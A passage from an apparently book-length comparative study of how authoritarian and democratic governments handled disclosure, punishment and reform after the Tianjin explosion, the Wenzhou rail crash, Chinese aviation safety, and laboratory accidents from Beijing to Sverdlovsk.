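Russia may have withheld facts about the Kursk and Nyonoksa accidents because they involved weapons. The warehouse that exploded in the Chinese port of Tianjin on 12 August 2015 belonged to a private company and held ordinary industrial chemicals, so military secrecy can't explain how officials behaved there. Ammonium nitrate, which did most of the damage, has also exploded in France, the United States and Lebanon, so similar accidents can be compared under different governments.

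### The fire and the explosions

Ruihai International Logistics stored export goods awaiting customs clearance, including nitrocellulose, a cotton-like material that is safe only while damp. The State Council's *Investigation Report on the Tianjin Port "8·12" Fire and Explosion* (2016) traced the fire to the nitrocellulose. The suppliers had tied its plastic bags with string instead of sealing them, and rough handling had broken some of the packaging. The temperature reached 36°C on the day of the fire, hot enough to heat the inside of a container to more than 65°C. The alcohol that kept the nitrocellulose damp evaporated, and the dry material heated itself until it caught fire at 10:51 p.m.

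Firefighters from a station across the road arrived five minutes later. Containers blocked their way, and nobody from Ruihai could tell them what was burning. They sprayed water on the neighbouring stacks to cool them. The South China Morning Post's *The tale of Tianjin* reports that the firefighters did not know that many of the chemicals react violently with water. The water may have made the fire worse, but the investigators attributed the explosions to heat. Burning nitrocellulose can exceed 1,000°C, and ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, can explode above about 400°C.

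The first explosion came at 11:34 p.m. and had the energy of about 15 tonnes of TNT. The second came 31 seconds later, with the energy of about 430 tonnes, and left a crater 97 metres wide. The explosions killed 165 people, including 99 firefighters and 11 police officers. Another eight people, five of them firefighters, were never found. Hospitals treated 798 injured people.

The site held 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, although port rules required companies to move it through without storing any. If Ruihai had obeyed that rule, the explosion would probably have been much smaller. The company also stored more than 40 times as much sodium cyanide, a deadly poison, as the site was designed to hold.

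### How Ruihai got its licences

According to *Failures, repeated* (Bloor, Boyle and Chintapatla, 2022), Ruihai's founders wanted to ship dangerous goods faster than their state-run rivals. The real owners, Yu Xuewei and Dong Shexuan, had other people hold their shares. Yu won over port officials with cash, shopping cards and golf outings, and one of them issued Ruihai five special approvals of a kind that no other company received. Dong used the connections of his father, a former police chief of the port. Even so, the company operated for 11 months without an approval or a licence. It obtained its full licence only seven weeks before the explosion.

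National rules required a warehouse like this to be at least 1,000 metres from public buildings and main transport routes. The nearest housing estate was about 560 metres away and a railway station about 630 metres away, according to a Xinhua report in the Zhengzhou Evening News (2015). The estate's developer said it had acquired the land in 2010, when only ordinary warehouses were nearby, and that nobody told it when that changed. The city's plan still reserved Ruihai's site for ordinary goods. A port company handling the planning application changed "dangerous goods warehouse" to "warehouse" on the form but left the original label on the attached drawing. Reviewers at the state-owned port group noticed the mismatch but approved the application.

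The State Council's investigators found failures at more than a dozen public bodies. Customs officers let Ruihai begin handling dangerous goods before it registered its customs area. District safety officials knew that it stored dangerous chemicals but supervised it as an ordinary trading firm. The port's fire brigade visited several times but never entered the customs area, where the fire later started. In their assessments, private consultants hid serious safety problems. Bribery explains the special approvals but not all of these failures. The port group was both a business and a regulator, and nobody had clear responsibility for safety in the customs area.

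Researchers disagree about how much the regulators mattered. Lu, Fu and Xue (2017), in *Research on Behavioural Causes of a Fire and Explosion Accident of "8·12" in Tianjin Port*, blame the company's organisation and conclude that outside factors had only a weak influence. *Case study of the Tianjin accident* (2019) puts much more weight on public institutions and argues that they tend to lag behind industrial growth in emerging economies. The case study is more convincing, because regulators could have closed Ruihai at any time during the 11 months it operated illegally. Its explanation is mainly about state capacity, though officials can also take bribes more safely where journalists and courts can't easily expose them.

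### What officials told the public

Residents' videos of the explosions spread online within hours, and censors began deleting posts. They removed a magazine article in which a firefighter said that nobody had warned the front line about the chemicals. Internet regulators shut or suspended 50 websites and punished more than 360 social media accounts for spreading rumours. A Beijing News journalist reported that police had chased him and two colleagues and made them delete their photographs. On 14 August officials abruptly ended a press conference when a reporter asked why such dangerous chemicals were so close to homes.

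Gao Huaiyou, deputy head of the city's safety bureau, told reporters he could not list the chemicals, because the explosion had wrecked the company's offices and its managers gave conflicting accounts. Both reasons were plausible, but his bureau was supposed to oversee chemical safety in the city. Prosecutors had him arrested on 10 September.

The censorship came too late to affect the explosions, but people nearby still needed to know about the cyanide. The authorities did not order the evacuation of everyone within three kilometres until 15 August. Investigators later found that pollution had killed nobody, so the delay seems to have done little harm.

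The central government's own newspapers soon joined the criticism, with the People's Daily attacking local officials for their lack of candour. Censors continued to suppress criticism of the national leadership. The economic model of censorship described earlier would predict this pattern, since exposing local officials helps a ruler control them at little risk to himself.

### The inquiry and the sentences

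The Tianjin inquiry was fast and detailed. Investigators questioned more than 600 people, according to Xinhua's *Report on the Special Major Fire and Explosion Accident*, and published their findings in under six months. They named the people they blamed and described what each had done. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety bulletin (2016) points out that the US Chemical Safety Board had published its report on a similar explosion in the town of West, Texas, only a week earlier, although that explosion happened in April 2013.

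But the investigation team included the Tianjin city government and the transport ministry, both of which it had to judge. The most senior people it recommended for punishment were deputy ministers and city leaders below the mayor. The investigators admitted that the city had been slow to release information and said this had "some negative effects". They did not mention the deleted posts and counted guiding public opinion among the achievements of the emergency response.

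In November 2016 Chinese courts sentenced 49 people, including 25 officials. Yu received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which courts normally reduce to life in prison.

### Whether the lessons held

The central government ordered nationwide inspections of businesses that handled dangerous chemicals. Less than three weeks after the Tianjin explosion, a chemical plant in Dongying, in nearby Shandong province, exploded and killed 13 people. Inspectors could hardly have reached every plant by then, so a later accident is a fairer test of whether the inspections worked. In 2017 the government also ordered dangerous chemical plants to move out of populated areas, with deadlines in 2020 and 2025.

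On 21 March 2019 a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, exploded and killed 78 people. The owner had illegally stored waste from making nitro compounds, some of it for years, and the waste heated itself until it caught fire, much as the nitrocellulose had in Tianjin. National inspectors had listed 13 safety problems at the plant a year earlier, and environmental officials had repeatedly fined the company. As at the Liushenyu mine, regulators knew a company was breaking the law but did not stop it. Courts later sentenced 53 people, and the city closed the whole industrial park.

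The Tianjin sentences did not deter the managers at Xiangshui, though they may have deterred others. The Tianjin investigators had complained that the penalties for breaking chemical safety rules were too light. Long prison terms after a disaster do little to prevent violations if owners expect only small fines unless a disaster follows.

More recent accidents don't show a clear difference between regimes. In April 2025 an explosion at an Iranian port near Bandar Abbas killed at least 57 people, and officials blamed dangerous cargo that its owners had not properly declared. A month later, an explosion at a pesticide plant in Gaomi, China, killed at least five people and left six missing. But an explosion at a drug factory in the Indian state of Telangana killed more than 40 people that June, and one at an explosives plant in Tennessee killed 16 in October. In March 2026 an explosion at a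 factory in Logan Township, New Jersey, critically injured several people. These are a few prominent cases, so they are weak evidence about accident rates.

### Bhopal, Toulouse, West and Beirut

In December 1984 about 40 tonnes of toxic gas leaked from an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, and other estimates are several times higher. India had elections and a free press, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had warned in print from 1982 that the plant could destroy the city. Engineers from the parent company also found serious hazards there in 1982. The state government did not act on Keswani's warnings, and in 1984 it gave people who had settled around the plant legal title to their land.

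The other three accidents involved ammonium nitrate. In Toulouse, France, a fertiliser factory's shed holding about 300 tonnes of it exploded in 2001, killing 31 people. The city had grown around the factory over several decades. In West, Texas, a fire in a fertiliser store set off an explosion in 2013 that killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had told state officials how much ammonium nitrate it kept, but the firefighters were not prepared for an explosion. In Beirut, port officials left 2,750 tonnes from an abandoned ship in a warehouse for six years, despite repeated written warnings. Much of it exploded in August 2020, killing about 218 people. Lebanon had contested elections and a lively press but a very weak state, and is best described as a hybrid regime.

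| Accident | Known hazard | Zoning | Inspection | Disclosure | Punishment | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | Press and company warnings from 1982 | Dense housing beside the plant | Weak state inspectorate | Scientific report after a year, judicial inquiry abandoned | Seven managers sentenced to two years each, after 25 years | New environmental law in 1986 |
| Toulouse, 2001 | Safety studies overlooked an explosion in the shed | City grew around the factory | Regular, but missed the danger | Public inquiries began within weeks | Suspended sentence and fines, after 16 years | 2003 law on homes near dangerous plants |
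| West, 2013 | Company had declared its stock | School, nursing home and flats within 200 metres | Last federal workplace safety inspection in 1985 | Full report after nearly 3 years | Fines, no convictions | Texas storage rules in 2015 |
| Tianjin, 2015 | Storage broke port rules | Homes at 560 metres, with a 1,000-metre rule | Visits that missed the customs area | Censorship, then full report after 6 months | 49 people sentenced | Inspections, plan to move plants |
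| Xiangshui, 2019 | 13 problems listed in 2018 | Villages and schools nearby | Repeated, with small fines | Full report after 8 months | 53 people sentenced | Industrial park closed |
| Beirut, 2020 | Written warnings for six years | Crowded districts beside the port | Officials knew but left it there | No full official report within five years | No convictions within five years | Little |

In most of these cases, someone in authority already knew about the danger. China punished far more people than any of the other countries, and did so much faster. The French reform may have been the most durable, because it gave the authorities power to buy out homes near existing plants. American reform was less consistent. After the explosion at West, code writers began revising the fire rules for ammonium nitrate, as Hsu describes in *The Behavior of Ammonium Nitrate in a Fire*. But the federal government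 tightened its rules on chemical accidents in 2017, repealed much of the change in 2019 and restored part of it in 2024.

### Why some explosions killed more people

The size of the explosion explains most of the difference in deaths between the four ammonium nitrate accidents. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy *W*, so the area it devastates grows with *W*^(2/3). If population density is the same, deaths should grow at the same rate. The Tianjin explosion had about 18 times the energy of the Toulouse explosion, so its expected death toll was about seven times as high (18^(2/3) ≈ 6.9). The actual toll was between five and six times as high.

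| Accident | Approximate energy in tonnes of TNT (*W*) | Dead and missing | Deaths divided by *W*^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 10 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Toulouse | 25 | 31 | 3.6 |
| Tianjin | 450 | 173 | 2.9 |
| Beirut | 800 | 218 | 2.5 |

The close agreement is partly luck. Estimates for Beirut alone range from about 500 to 1,100 tonnes, and the number of people nearby differed in each case. Still, nothing suggests that China's authoritarianism made the Tianjin explosion unusually deadly for its size. The formula doesn't fit the Bhopal disaster because gas drifts with the wind, but the death toll there also depended on quantity and distance. About 40 tonnes of toxic gas killed thousands of people because so many were asleep close to the plant.

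Safety distances protect firefighters less than residents, because firefighters work inside them. Firefighters and police made up two thirds of the confirmed dead in Tianjin, and emergency responders made up four fifths of the dead at West. Moving the homes near Ruihai's warehouse to 1,000 metres away would have prevented many injuries, but an accurate list of the chemicals stored there might have saved more lives.

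Regime type could still affect how much hazardous material a company stores and how close people live to it. Ruihai's neighbours had little chance to object to a danger that nobody had told them about, and censorship and weak courts make such secrets easier to keep. However, India's free press did not prevent the Bhopal disaster, and officials in Beirut left a larger stock of ammonium nitrate in place for six years. These accidents suggest that authoritarian rule made a clear difference to what the public could learn in the first days and to how harshly courts punished those responsible. They provide much weaker evidence that it made the accidents more likely or more deadly.

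## The 2011 Wenzhou train collision and China's later rail and air safety record

Few people living near the Tianjin warehouse knew what it held before it exploded. Outsiders can watch railways and airlines much more easily, because passengers carry phones and their families notice when a train doesn't arrive. China's leaders have also treated both as national priorities. The safety record of China's railways and airlines therefore gives some idea of how safe an authoritarian state can make a technology in favourable conditions.

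### A railway built in a hurry

China opened its first 350 km/h line, between Beijing and Tianjin, in August 2008. By 2011 it had more than 8,000 kilometres of high-speed railway, counting upgraded older lines. The Ministry of Railways planned the lines, ran the trains and regulated their safety, so the officials who wanted a line open on time also decided whether it was safe to open. The ministry borrowed heavily to build so fast. Xin (2011), in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*, put its liabilities at 2.1 trillion yuan by mid-2011, up nearly half in 18 months.

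The railway minister, Liu Zhijun, pressed his staff to keep raising speeds in trials, according to Dialogue Earth's *End of the high-speed myth?*. The party removed him in February 2011 over corruption, and a court later gave him a suspended death sentence for taking bribes. His successor, Sheng Guangzu, soon announced lower top speeds, but the Beijing–Shanghai line still opened on 30 June, the eve of the party's 90th anniversary. A week later a ministry spokesman claimed that Chinese high-speed technology was far superior to Japan's, the China Media Project reported.

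### The collision

Railways detect trains with track circuits, which send a weak current through the rails. A train's wheels divert the current before it reaches the receiver at the far end, and the receiver then registers that section of track as occupied. Engineers normally make this equipment fail-safe, so a broken wire or failed power supply also registers as a train and turns the signals red.

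On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning blew a fuse in a signalling unit near Wenzhou, in eastern China. The unit did not fail safely, because it kept using its last reading from before the fault, when the track was empty. In Railway Gazette's account, which is based on the official investigation, a technician noticed three faulty signals but missed a fourth, which was showing a false green. The dispatcher, Zhang Hua, was handling at least ten trains in a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute. He told the driver of train D3115 to proceed, but to stay below 20 km/h and watch the track ahead if he met a red light.

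The faulty signalling then triggered D3115's automatic protection system, which stopped the train on a section that the control centre's display showed as empty. The driver tried to override the system and could not reach Zhang by radio. Zhang saw a clear track on the display and sent the next train, D301, forward. After more than seven minutes, D3115 started moving again and entered a section where detection still worked, so it reappeared on the display. The dispatchers tried to warn D301, but less than a minute later it hit D3115 at 99 km/h. Four carriages fell from a viaduct more than 20 metres high, and 40 of the roughly 1,630 people on the two trains died.

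Neither train was going unusually fast, so Liu's speed records did not directly cause the crash, but the rush to build probably contributed by leading to flawed equipment. The government's statement on the investigation blamed "serious design flaws" and a string of procurement errors, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). In an MIT thesis, *Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China*, Dong found wider failings at the ministry, which had not analysed hazards systematically, had no clear policy on trading performance against safety, and did not enforce its vague safety requirements.

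### The buried carriages and the official report

Within 48 hours of the crash, excavators had broken up the wrecked carriages, and workers had buried parts of them beside the viaduct. Many people suspected the authorities were destroying evidence. A railway worker told the Zhengzhou Evening News (2011) that the site was too cramped for heavy rescue equipment, so crews had dug a pit and pushed the wreckage in to make room. He said crews had also buried wreckage after a 2008 collision in Shandong that killed 72 people, but only after investigators had finished collecting evidence. The comparison makes the Wenzhou burial look worse, because the inquiry there had barely begun. Rescuers had also found a two-year-old girl alive 21 hours after the crash, which added to the suspicion that officials cared more about reopening the line than about finding survivors.

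The party's propaganda department told journalists not to question the official account or link the crash to high-speed rail's rapid growth. Many, including some in state media, ignored the order, and passengers and bloggers had already spread photographs. The authorities soon dug up the wreckage. After families objected, they raised compensation for each death from a provisional 500,000 yuan to 915,000 within a week.

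The investigators' report was due by 20 November, and state media criticised the government when it missed that deadline. Investigators blamed 54 people in the report, which came out on 28 December. Cabinet officials also faulted the ministry for mishandling the rescue and releasing information too slowly, according to AFP's *China blames design flaws for rail crash* (The Financial Express, 2011). The most prominent person blamed was Liu, whom the party had already disgraced, so naming him did the leadership little harm.

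The government began making changes before the investigation report came out. On 10 August the State Council decided to lower train speeds and suspend approval of new lines. According to Xin, the ministry recalled the flawed equipment and modified the controls on three lines, so the fault was probably not confined to Wenzhou. The ministry also planned to cut investment by 15 percent in 2012, though its debts were already a reason to do so.

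In March 2013 the government abolished the Ministry of Railways. A state company took over running the trains, and a new National Railway Administration took over safety regulation. Dong had recommended a separate safety authority the year before. The new regulator still answers to the government, but unlike the ministry, it does not run the trains it inspects.

### China, Japan, Germany and Spain

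China's high-speed network has since grown to about 50,000 kilometres without another crash on the scale of Wenzhou. In June 2022 a train hit a landslide in Guizhou province and derailed, killing the driver. The table gives deaths of passengers and crew in collisions and derailments. Its passenger-kilometre figures are rough totals based on each country's railway statistics.

| Country | Fatal accidents | Deaths | Passenger-km (billions) | Deaths per billion passenger-km |
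|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, from 2008 | Wenzhou 2011, Guizhou 2022 | 41 | 9,000 | 0.005 |
| Japan, from 1964 | None | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Germany, from 1991 | Eschede 1998 | 101 | 700 | 0.14 |
| Spain, from 1992 | Santiago 2013, Adamuz 2026, Urda 2026 | 195 | 300 | 0.65 |

Japan, a democracy, has the best record, but China's is far better than Germany's or Spain's. At the end of 2011, China's rate was about 0.24 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, higher than Germany's is now, because Chinese high-speed trains had covered only about 170 billion passenger-kilometres by then.

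The difference between China and Germany could easily be chance. Each has had one major accident, and if the risk per passenger-kilometre were the same in both countries, there would be about a 14 percent chance of at least one of the two happening in Germany. The difference between China and Spain is harder to attribute to chance. Spanish trains carry fewer people (538 were on the two trains at Urda), so Spain may need three times as many train journeys for the same passenger-kilometres. Even allowing for that, the chance that at least three of the four major accidents in China and Spain would be Spanish is only about 0.3 percent. This figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because Spain was included in the comparison partly for its accidents.

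Concealment can't explain China's low rate, because nobody could hide a crash that killed dozens of passengers on a busy line.

### Adamuz and Urda

Spain's two accidents in 2026 show how known hazards can persist in a democracy. On 18 January, a train derailed on a broken rail at Adamuz, in southern Spain, and another train hit it, killing 46 people. A break in a rail should interrupt the track circuit's current, but the current flowed through other paths. The voltage dropped from about 2.2 to 1.5 volts the evening before, but the system gave a warning only below 0.78 volts, according to *Spanish police report* (Saíz-Pardo and Balín, 2026). In the 22 hours before the derailment, 47 trains crossed the break.

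The railway's managers had reason to know about this weakness. Sur in English's *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* reports that a 2018 test confirmed that the existing equipment did not meet the requirement for detecting breaks. Track monitoring systems had found only 18 of the 44 broken rails since 2017. The investigators warned that the system still could not reliably detect a similar break.

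The accident at Urda, south of Madrid, closely resembled Wenzhou. At 8:31 a.m. on 28 October, a train protection system failed and a train run by the private company Iryo stopped at a signal. Controllers in Madrid apparently gave a wrong order that let a state-owned train follow it. The second train hit the Iryo train at 160 to 200 km/h, 22 minutes after the fault, and 69 people died. The transport minister blamed a single human error, but investigators pointed to a "chain of faults, instructions and actions", according to Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026). Antena 3's *Urda, un mes después de la tragedia* reported that they also recommended that drivers proceed on sight when trains restart after certain faults. At Wenzhou, D3115's driver had received similar instructions, but D301's driver had not.

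Within three weeks the minister and the heads of the track company and the state train operator had lost their posts, according to El Español's *La Agencia Ferroviaria de la UE llega a España* (2026). Spain's investigators could contradict a sitting minister, whereas China's inquiry answered to the cabinet. But only nine of the Spanish investigating body's 15 railway posts were filled in December, so it had borrowed experts on ships and aircraft, according to El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026).

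### How Chinese flying became safe

Chinese airlines were among the most dangerous in the world in the early 1990s. Between July 1992 and June 1994, crashes at Nanjing, Guilin and Xi'an killed more than 400 people. The airlines carried about 100 million passengers from 1992 through 1994, so these crashes alone caused about 4,000 deaths per billion passengers. From 2011 to 2025 the rate was about 18 per billion, and all of those deaths came from one crash.

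The government began separating the airlines from their regulator in the late 1980s, about 25 years before it did the same for the railways. During the 1990s airlines replaced Soviet aircraft with Western ones. Boeing and the American aviation regulator helped to train Chinese pilots, mechanics and inspectors, and China modelled its safety rules closely on American ones. Chinese airlines also wanted to fly abroad, which meant satisfying foreign regulators. In the late 1990s China began requiring airliners to carry recorders that let managers check how each flight had gone. This partly solved the problem of subordinates being afraid to report mistakes, because managers could learn of a bad landing without the pilot having to report it.

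After a crash at Yichun in 2010 killed 44 people, Chinese airlines had no fatal crash for more than 11 years. American airlines did somewhat better from 2011 to 2025 overall, with between five and six deaths per billion passengers. But most of those deaths also came from one accident, the collision over Washington in January 2025, so the difference between the countries means little. China's improvement over time is much stronger evidence, and it happened without any move towards democracy.

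### China Eastern flight 5735

The one fatal crash in those figures killed all 132 people on China Eastern flight 5735, which dived into a hillside in Guangxi on 21 March 2022. The airline quickly grounded its fleet of more than 200 Boeing 737-800s, the type that crashed, and returned them to service the following month. International standards call for a final report within about a year, but China had not published one by May 2026. Its regulator had also issued no update on two of the crash's anniversaries.

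Most public information about the cause of the 2022 China Eastern crash comes from the United States. American investigators took part because the aircraft was American-made, and on 1 May 2026 they released flight data after a freedom of information request. The data show that the fuel switches for both engines moved to "cutoff" together at 29,000 feet, according to AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off*. A pilot has to pull each switch out before moving it, so they are unlikely to have been moved by accident. The control wheel then moved back and forth as the aircraft rolled. A former American investigator told WTOP News, in *Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle came before 2022 China plane* (2026), that this looked like a struggle, though he did not think it conclusive. The cockpit voice recording could help settle the matter, but China decides whether to release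 it.

Chinese authorities have reportedly cited national security as their reason for withholding the report, according to The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash points to a deliberate fuel*. France, by contrast, disclosed its findings quickly in a similar case. After a Germanwings airliner crashed in the Alps in March 2015, killing 150 people, a French prosecutor announced within two days that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately. Investigators published their final report within a year, with recommendations on pilots' mental health. India published a preliminary report on the fuel switches a month after an Air India crash killed 260 people in June 2025, although V-Dem by then classified India as an electoral autocracy.

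If a pilot did crash flight 5735 deliberately, China's silence may have kept other airlines from learning what his employer knew about his health and whether anyone could have stopped him, but it hasn't hidden a fault in the aircraft from them. The crash takes little away from China's record on accident rates, but the silence about it is a clear failure of disclosure.

### Conditions for high safety

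China's aviation record suggests that an authoritarian state can match rich democracies on safety when crashes are hard to hide, foreign standards apply, influential people fly and leaders prioritize safety. Most of these conditions were missing from China's small coal mines, where safety depended much more on enforcement campaigns. The Gulf monarchies' large airlines operate under similar conditions to Chinese airlines, and Emirates, Etihad and Qatar Airways had not lost a passenger in a crash by 2025. The monarchies are also rich, which may account for much of their airlines' success.

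Visibility seems especially important. The Soviet Union also gave aviation a high priority, but its newspapers usually reported crashes only if foreigners were aboard or the victims were prominent. Its airline, Aeroflot, had dozens of fatal crashes in the 1970s. The victims' social position also mattered at Wenzhou. The Daily Beast's *China's Gilded Age Growing Pains* quotes the journalist Evan Osnos arguing that the crash struck middle-class people who accepted the party's rule as long as it was reasonably competent.

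Making an industry a priority for top leaders is a less reliable way to keep it safe. High-speed rail was already a prestige project before Wenzhou, but its leaders wanted speed and new lines. Safety improved after the crash embarrassed them. The railways had no foreign regulator to satisfy, so their later record suggests that foreign standards help but aren't essential.

Track workers may not have the same protection as passengers. A train killed nine railway workers in Gansu province in June 2021, and a test train killed 11 in Kunming in November 2025. The rate of deaths per passenger-kilometre excludes these 20 deaths.

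## Laboratory accidents in China, the Soviet Union and the democracies

Laboratory accidents are much easier to hide or overlook than rail and air crashes. A worker who catches the germ she is studying may think she has flu, and her employer may never connect the illness with her work. Records of laboratory accidents are therefore the weakest evidence for comparing regimes.

Most countries grade laboratories by biosafety level, from 1 to 4. Level 1 laboratories handle microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, and level 2 handles moderately dangerous ones such as salmonella. Level 3 is for pathogens that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the SARS virus. Fans draw air into these rooms so that contaminated air can't drift out, and filters clean the exhaust. At level 4, for viruses like Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed to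 sealed cabinets.

Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023). Nobody knows how much dangerous work each country does, either. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 level 4 laboratories worldwide in about 2010, but gives only a rough figure of several thousand for level 3, including 1,362 in the United States. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concludes that every earlier list of such accidents is incomplete, partly because they rely on people reporting their own mistakes.

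### Beijing, Harbin and Lanzhou

In early 2004 the SARS virus escaped from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, investigators found that researchers had treated the virus with chemicals in a level 3 laboratory to kill it, then used it in an ordinary laboratory that studied diarrhoea viruses. Nobody had checked that the treatment worked, and some of the virus probably survived.

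A student at the ordinary laboratory fell ill on 25 March. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. A second researcher fell ill in April, bringing the total to nine cases. Doctors did not recognise the outbreak until about 22 April, four weeks after the student fell ill, and the health ministry told the World Health Organization (WHO) the same day.

The institute had missed an earlier warning when two other members of the same laboratory fell ill with SARS-like symptoms in early February. Investigators later found antibodies to the virus in their blood, and testing them at the time might have prevented the outbreak. Still, the government was far more open than it had been about SARS a year earlier. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) reports that a joint team of Chinese and WHO investigators entered the institute just over a week after the announcement.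 On 1 July the ministry accepted the resignations of the Chinese CDC's director and his deputy and removed three other officials, according to Zhang's *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (2004).

The second accident happened in December 2010, when students at Northeast Agricultural University in Harbin dissected four goats that had brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that can give people recurring fever and severe joint pain. The Zhengzhou Evening News reported that staff had bought the goats without the required health certificate and that 110 students took part in classes that used them. One student said the teachers had worked without gloves. Twenty-seven students and a teacher caught the disease.

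The first student tested positive on 14 March 2011, but the case became national news only in September. *Dean, secretary deposed after group infection* (Lu, 2011) reports that the university had by then dismissed the dean and the party secretary of its veterinary school. The university's vice-president apologised on 5 September and offered each student 61,000 yuan. *Infected students in payout wrangle* (Cang and Zhou, 2011) reports that ten students refused and asked for 340,000.

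The largest accident was at a state-owned vaccine plant in Lanzhou, in north-west China. Between 24 July and 20 August 2019, the plant used expired disinfectant while making brucellosis vaccine, and live bacteria escaped in its exhaust. More than 10,000 people lived within a kilometre, according to Yang Ge's *One Year Later, China's 'Quieter Outbreak' Still Plays Out* (2020).

Residents began to fall ill around September. The company covered up the leak, and local officials disclosed it only on 26 December. They said that about 200 people had antibodies and that the bacteria would not harm anyone's health. China Daily reported that 181 of these people were at a veterinary institute near the plant and that only one had symptoms. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Caixin (2020) revealed that more than 3,000 people had tested positive by the end of February. The city confirmed the figure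 the next day and began testing more widely.

By the end of November, 10,528 of the 70,000 people tested were positive, according to Caixin's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Leak Claims More Than 10,000 Victims* (2020). A positive test doesn't mean someone became ill, but thousands of patients waited months for a diagnosis and missed the best time for treatment. The company punished eight employees and paid people who signed an agreement an average of about 7,450 yuan each, roughly an eighth of what the Harbin students had turned down.

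The pathogens in these accidents infected people in an ordinary laboratory, a classroom and the streets around a factory, where staff did not expect live pathogens or safety rules were looser than in a level 3 or 4 laboratory. None of the accidents began with a leak from such a laboratory.

### China's new rules

China changed its rules after each accident. In November 2004 the State Council issued the country's first general regulation on the safety of laboratories that handle pathogens. After the Harbin infections, the Education Ministry ordered universities to inspect their animal laboratories, quarantine animals properly and train staff. These rules did little to prevent the Lanzhou leak, which came from a production line, because they were written for laboratories and universities.

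The Biosecurity Law, in force since 15 April 2021, is much broader. Legislators had begun work on it before the COVID-19 pandemic, which made it more urgent. The law requires researchers to handle each pathogen in a laboratory of the right level and to keep track of experimental animals. It also applies laboratory safety rules to factory workshops that handle pathogens, including plants like the one in Lanzhou. The law bans anyone from concealing or delaying a required report of an infectious disease, or stopping someone else from making one.

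These reports go to the authorities, however, and the law doesn't require laboratories to publish their accidents. State bodies decide what to release about major incidents. The law also forbids spreading false biosecurity information, which is close to what the police in Wuhan accused Li Wenliang of doing.

China's health authorities updated the list that sets the required biosafety level for each pathogen in 2023. A revised infectious disease law, in force since September 2025, offers rewards for reporting unexplained outbreaks and protects people whose reports turn out to be mistaken. In the model of concealment described earlier, this makes reporting less risky for a doctor or a neighbour, but does less for a laboratory director whose own mistake caused the outbreak. China has published too few incident figures since 2021 for outsiders to judge whether its laboratories have become safer.

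### Sverdlovsk

The clearest proven case of a government hiding a laboratory accident is the anthrax leak of 2 April 1979, when spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) cites accounts from people in the weapons programme that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest explanation would have exposed an illegal programme.

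Officials told residents that the anthrax came from infected meat. They put up posters warning people not to eat uninspected meat, and burned any they found in vehicles entering the city. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. A journalist at a local newspaper told the NZ Herald that when a New York Times correspondent rang the paper, its editor told the staff to stop answering long-distance calls.

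The story convinced some experienced scientists. In 1988 Soviet doctors told American audiences that there had been 96 cases and 64 deaths, and that all the deaths came from eating infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, called this explanation "completely plausible". American intelligence agencies had suspected an accident at the compound since 1980. Some émigré reports put the death toll at about a thousand. The Soviet figure was much closer to the truth, although the explanation was false.

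Only after the Soviet Union had ended did the government admit that military work had caused the outbreak. Boris Yeltsin, the region's party chief in 1979, said so in May 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that American intelligence analysts saw this as final vindication. That summer Meselson took a team to the city to find independent evidence.

For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. The hospital records were missing, so they used a list the government had kept to compensate families, names on gravestones, interviews with relatives and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They then worked out where 66 of the 77 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19.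 Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages, up to 50 kilometres away.

The wind direction and the patients' movements date the release to 2 April. Five of the patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended military classes there, which began that day. The wind blew along the strip for most of the day and rarely did so again that month. Cases caused by infected meat would not have followed the wind, so this is very strong evidence of an airborne release.

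The concealment may have increased the death toll. Meselson and colleagues give dates of death for 62 victims. None died before 8 April, six days after the release, and 41 died after 11 April, when doctors confirmed anthrax. Antibiotics can prevent anthrax in people who have inhaled spores but have not yet fallen ill. Medical teams gave them to patients' households, but without a map of the plume they did not know who else needed treatment. If the compound's commanders knew about the missing filter within a day or two, a warning could have saved many of the victims.

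The Soviet leadership hid its biological weapons programme as well as the accident. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents that show leaders debating the cover-up in the last years of the Cold War. In 1998 a Russian general still denied that the compound had caused the deaths.

The American military has hidden the cause of an accident too. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near the army's Dugway testing ground in Utah after a test of nerve agent. The army paid for the sheep but did not accept responsibility. Its report, which found nerve agent in the dead animals, did not become public until 1998. No people died, so the army had less to hide than the Soviet government did.

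### Singapore, Taiwan, Britain and the United States

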